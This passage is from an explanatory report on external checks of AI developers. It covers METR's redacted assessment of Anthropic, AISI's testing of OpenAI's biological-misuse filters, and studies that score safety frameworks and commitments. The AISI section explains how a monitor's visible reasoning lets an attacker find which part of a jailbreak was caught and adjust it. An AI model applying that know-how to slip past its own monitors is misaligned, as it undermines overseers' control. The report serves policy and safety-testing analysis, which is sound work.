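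METR had disagreed with Anthropic on this subject before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR published its original review with an updated one, which anticipated changes Anthropic was going to make to the public report. A review can evidently improve a company's argument, but this one gave METR no say over the model's release.

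### What Anthropic redacted

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

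The company's reason has some merit, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to rivals, including careless ones, and publishing it could make the problem worse. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

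But METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team wasn't unanimous on the main estimate. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis of data they can't see. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, a regulator.

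Even the redacted version was of some use as a check. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared it with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted text. That same week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. There is no public evidence of whether METR's assessment influenced Anthropic's statement on November 10 that it had met the threshold.

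Anthropic says it wants more checks of this kind. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But the supply of evaluators is limited. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and it also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. METR is a small non-profit, and if it overlooks a type of risk, much of the industry's outside checking could miss it too.

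### The UK institute and OpenAI's biology filters

METR's assessment at Anthropic did not cover filters. The UK's AISI is probably the most experienced outside tester of filters, and it also depends on companies for access.

AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 shows what a willing company can provide. AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May, before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. In September, OpenAI said it had given AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that didn't refuse requests, the internal policies behind the filters, and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations.

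The monitor's reasoning is especially useful to a tester because it may show which part of an attack was detected, so the tester can change that part and try again. A refusal shows only that the attack failed. An ordinary attacker can't see the reasoning and would probably need longer to find the same weakness. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the company responded by fixing software, training classifiers on the new attacks or changing how it enforced its policies.

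These tests found weaknesses in time for OpenAI to address them. They didn't certify that the repaired filters were strong enough, and AISI had no power to delay either product. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 didn't stop that model's release either. Most of what the public knows about the 2025 work comes from OpenAI, which chose what to describe.

### Studies that score companies

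Most companies' promises never get this much attention from anyone with inside access. Several groups instead compare companies using mainly public documents.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better without inventing new practices.

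Companies received some of their lowest marks for defining how much risk they would accept. All scored below 25%, because they used terms such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. It is hard to say that a company has broken a promise to stay below a limit it hasn't defined. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' practices as well as their frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies using public documents, benchmark results, survey answers and other evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66 and OpenAI's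 as 2.28. The gap between them doesn't mean much, because a different panel could easily have weighted the evidence differently.

A third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025), scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights (a model's parameters) against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. When MIT Technology Review asked the original seven signatories in 2024 what they had done in the first year, it found more red-teaming but couldn't tell whether the companies would have done it without the pledges.

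| Study | Overall result | On predeployment assessment | On filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Median 18%, best 34% | Risk analysis and evaluation: median 17% | Part of risk treatment, which also covers other safeguards: median 21% |
| Future of Life Institute | F to C+ | Risk assessment: three companies got C+, the other six D+ or lower | Not a separate domain |
| Jennifer Wang and colleagues | Average just over half, best 83% | Red-teaming before release is one of the eight commitments | Not among the commitments |

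OpenAI led the institute's risk assessment domain because it ran a wider range of tests and used more varied outside testers. The figures are much less informative about filters. The institute's reviewers called Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers a constructive attempt to deal with the most extreme risks, but judged the industry's efforts on those risks "entirely inadequate". None of the three studies ranks companies by how often their filters miss a dangerous exchange or refuse a harmless one. Those rates would help people choose between chatbots, but comparing them would require testing every product with the same attacks and the same ordinary traffic.

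### Disclosure is easier to score than practice

Researchers can score a company's published commitments, but they usually can't see whether the company kept them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company with excellent filters would score badly if it published nothing, while a detailed published policy could earn a high score that the company kept even during an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

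The low scores for protecting model weights also need careful interpretation. Companies have good reason not to publish how they guard the weights, since the details would help a thief. A scorer working from public documents therefore can't tell whether a zero reflects weak security or a decision not to disclose it.

Google DeepMind made a similar objection in July 2025, when The Guardian asked it about critical scores from the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, Stelling's organisation. The company replied that its safety work went well beyond what the reports had captured. This may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it, which is an argument for letting an auditor in. Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work but can show some of it to people who can report on the risks.

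### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

Outsiders can check some commitments without inside access. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of the 16 developers that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that it still hadn't published one.

More often, companies rewrite their commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, according to the institute's reviewers. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

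Developers justify this by arguing that if the most careful developer stops and its customers move to a less careful one, the world may end up no safer. But every developer can say the same about the others, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry. They also found revisions that made frameworks weaker or less specific without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell whether it revised its framework because it learned something or because it was backing away from its commitments.

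Evidence for the index ended on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the other standards compared

ISO/IEC 42001 has an established system of outside audits, unlike frontier safety frameworks. In December 2023, two international standards bodies published it as a standard for how organisations manage AI. A company that follows it assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, keeps records, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An accredited firm can then certify the company, normally for three years with yearly checks. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

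The certificate shows that the company has a working process, but not that its models are safe, because the standard sets no limit on risk and applies equally to a firm that sorts job applications and one that builds frontier models. Two certified companies could have very different filters. The standard includes a control under which a company checks that a system meets its requirements before deployment, but a company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

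The table compares the standard with the EU's Code, the White House Accord and the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. The last column shows that the company nearly always holds the power to stop a release. For instance, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute has asked the company to change that.

| | Assessment before release? | Filtering? | Outsiders? | Can it block a release? |
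|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Required | Suggested, as one of eight examples of safeguards | External evaluators, with two exceptions; the AI Office gets the Model Report | The company must hold back a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. The AI Office can restrict a model, but under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Not spelled out; internal controls monitor models during training and use | Not mentioned | An external auditor or evaluator | No |
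| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required as part of a general risk process, with no set tests for dangerous capabilities | No specific requirement | A certification body, if the company wants a certificate | No. The certifier can only withhold or withdraw the certificate |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Required for new frontier models | Suggested, as one possible safeguard | When OpenAI decides that a release warrants it | Yes, by decision of OpenAI's leadership |
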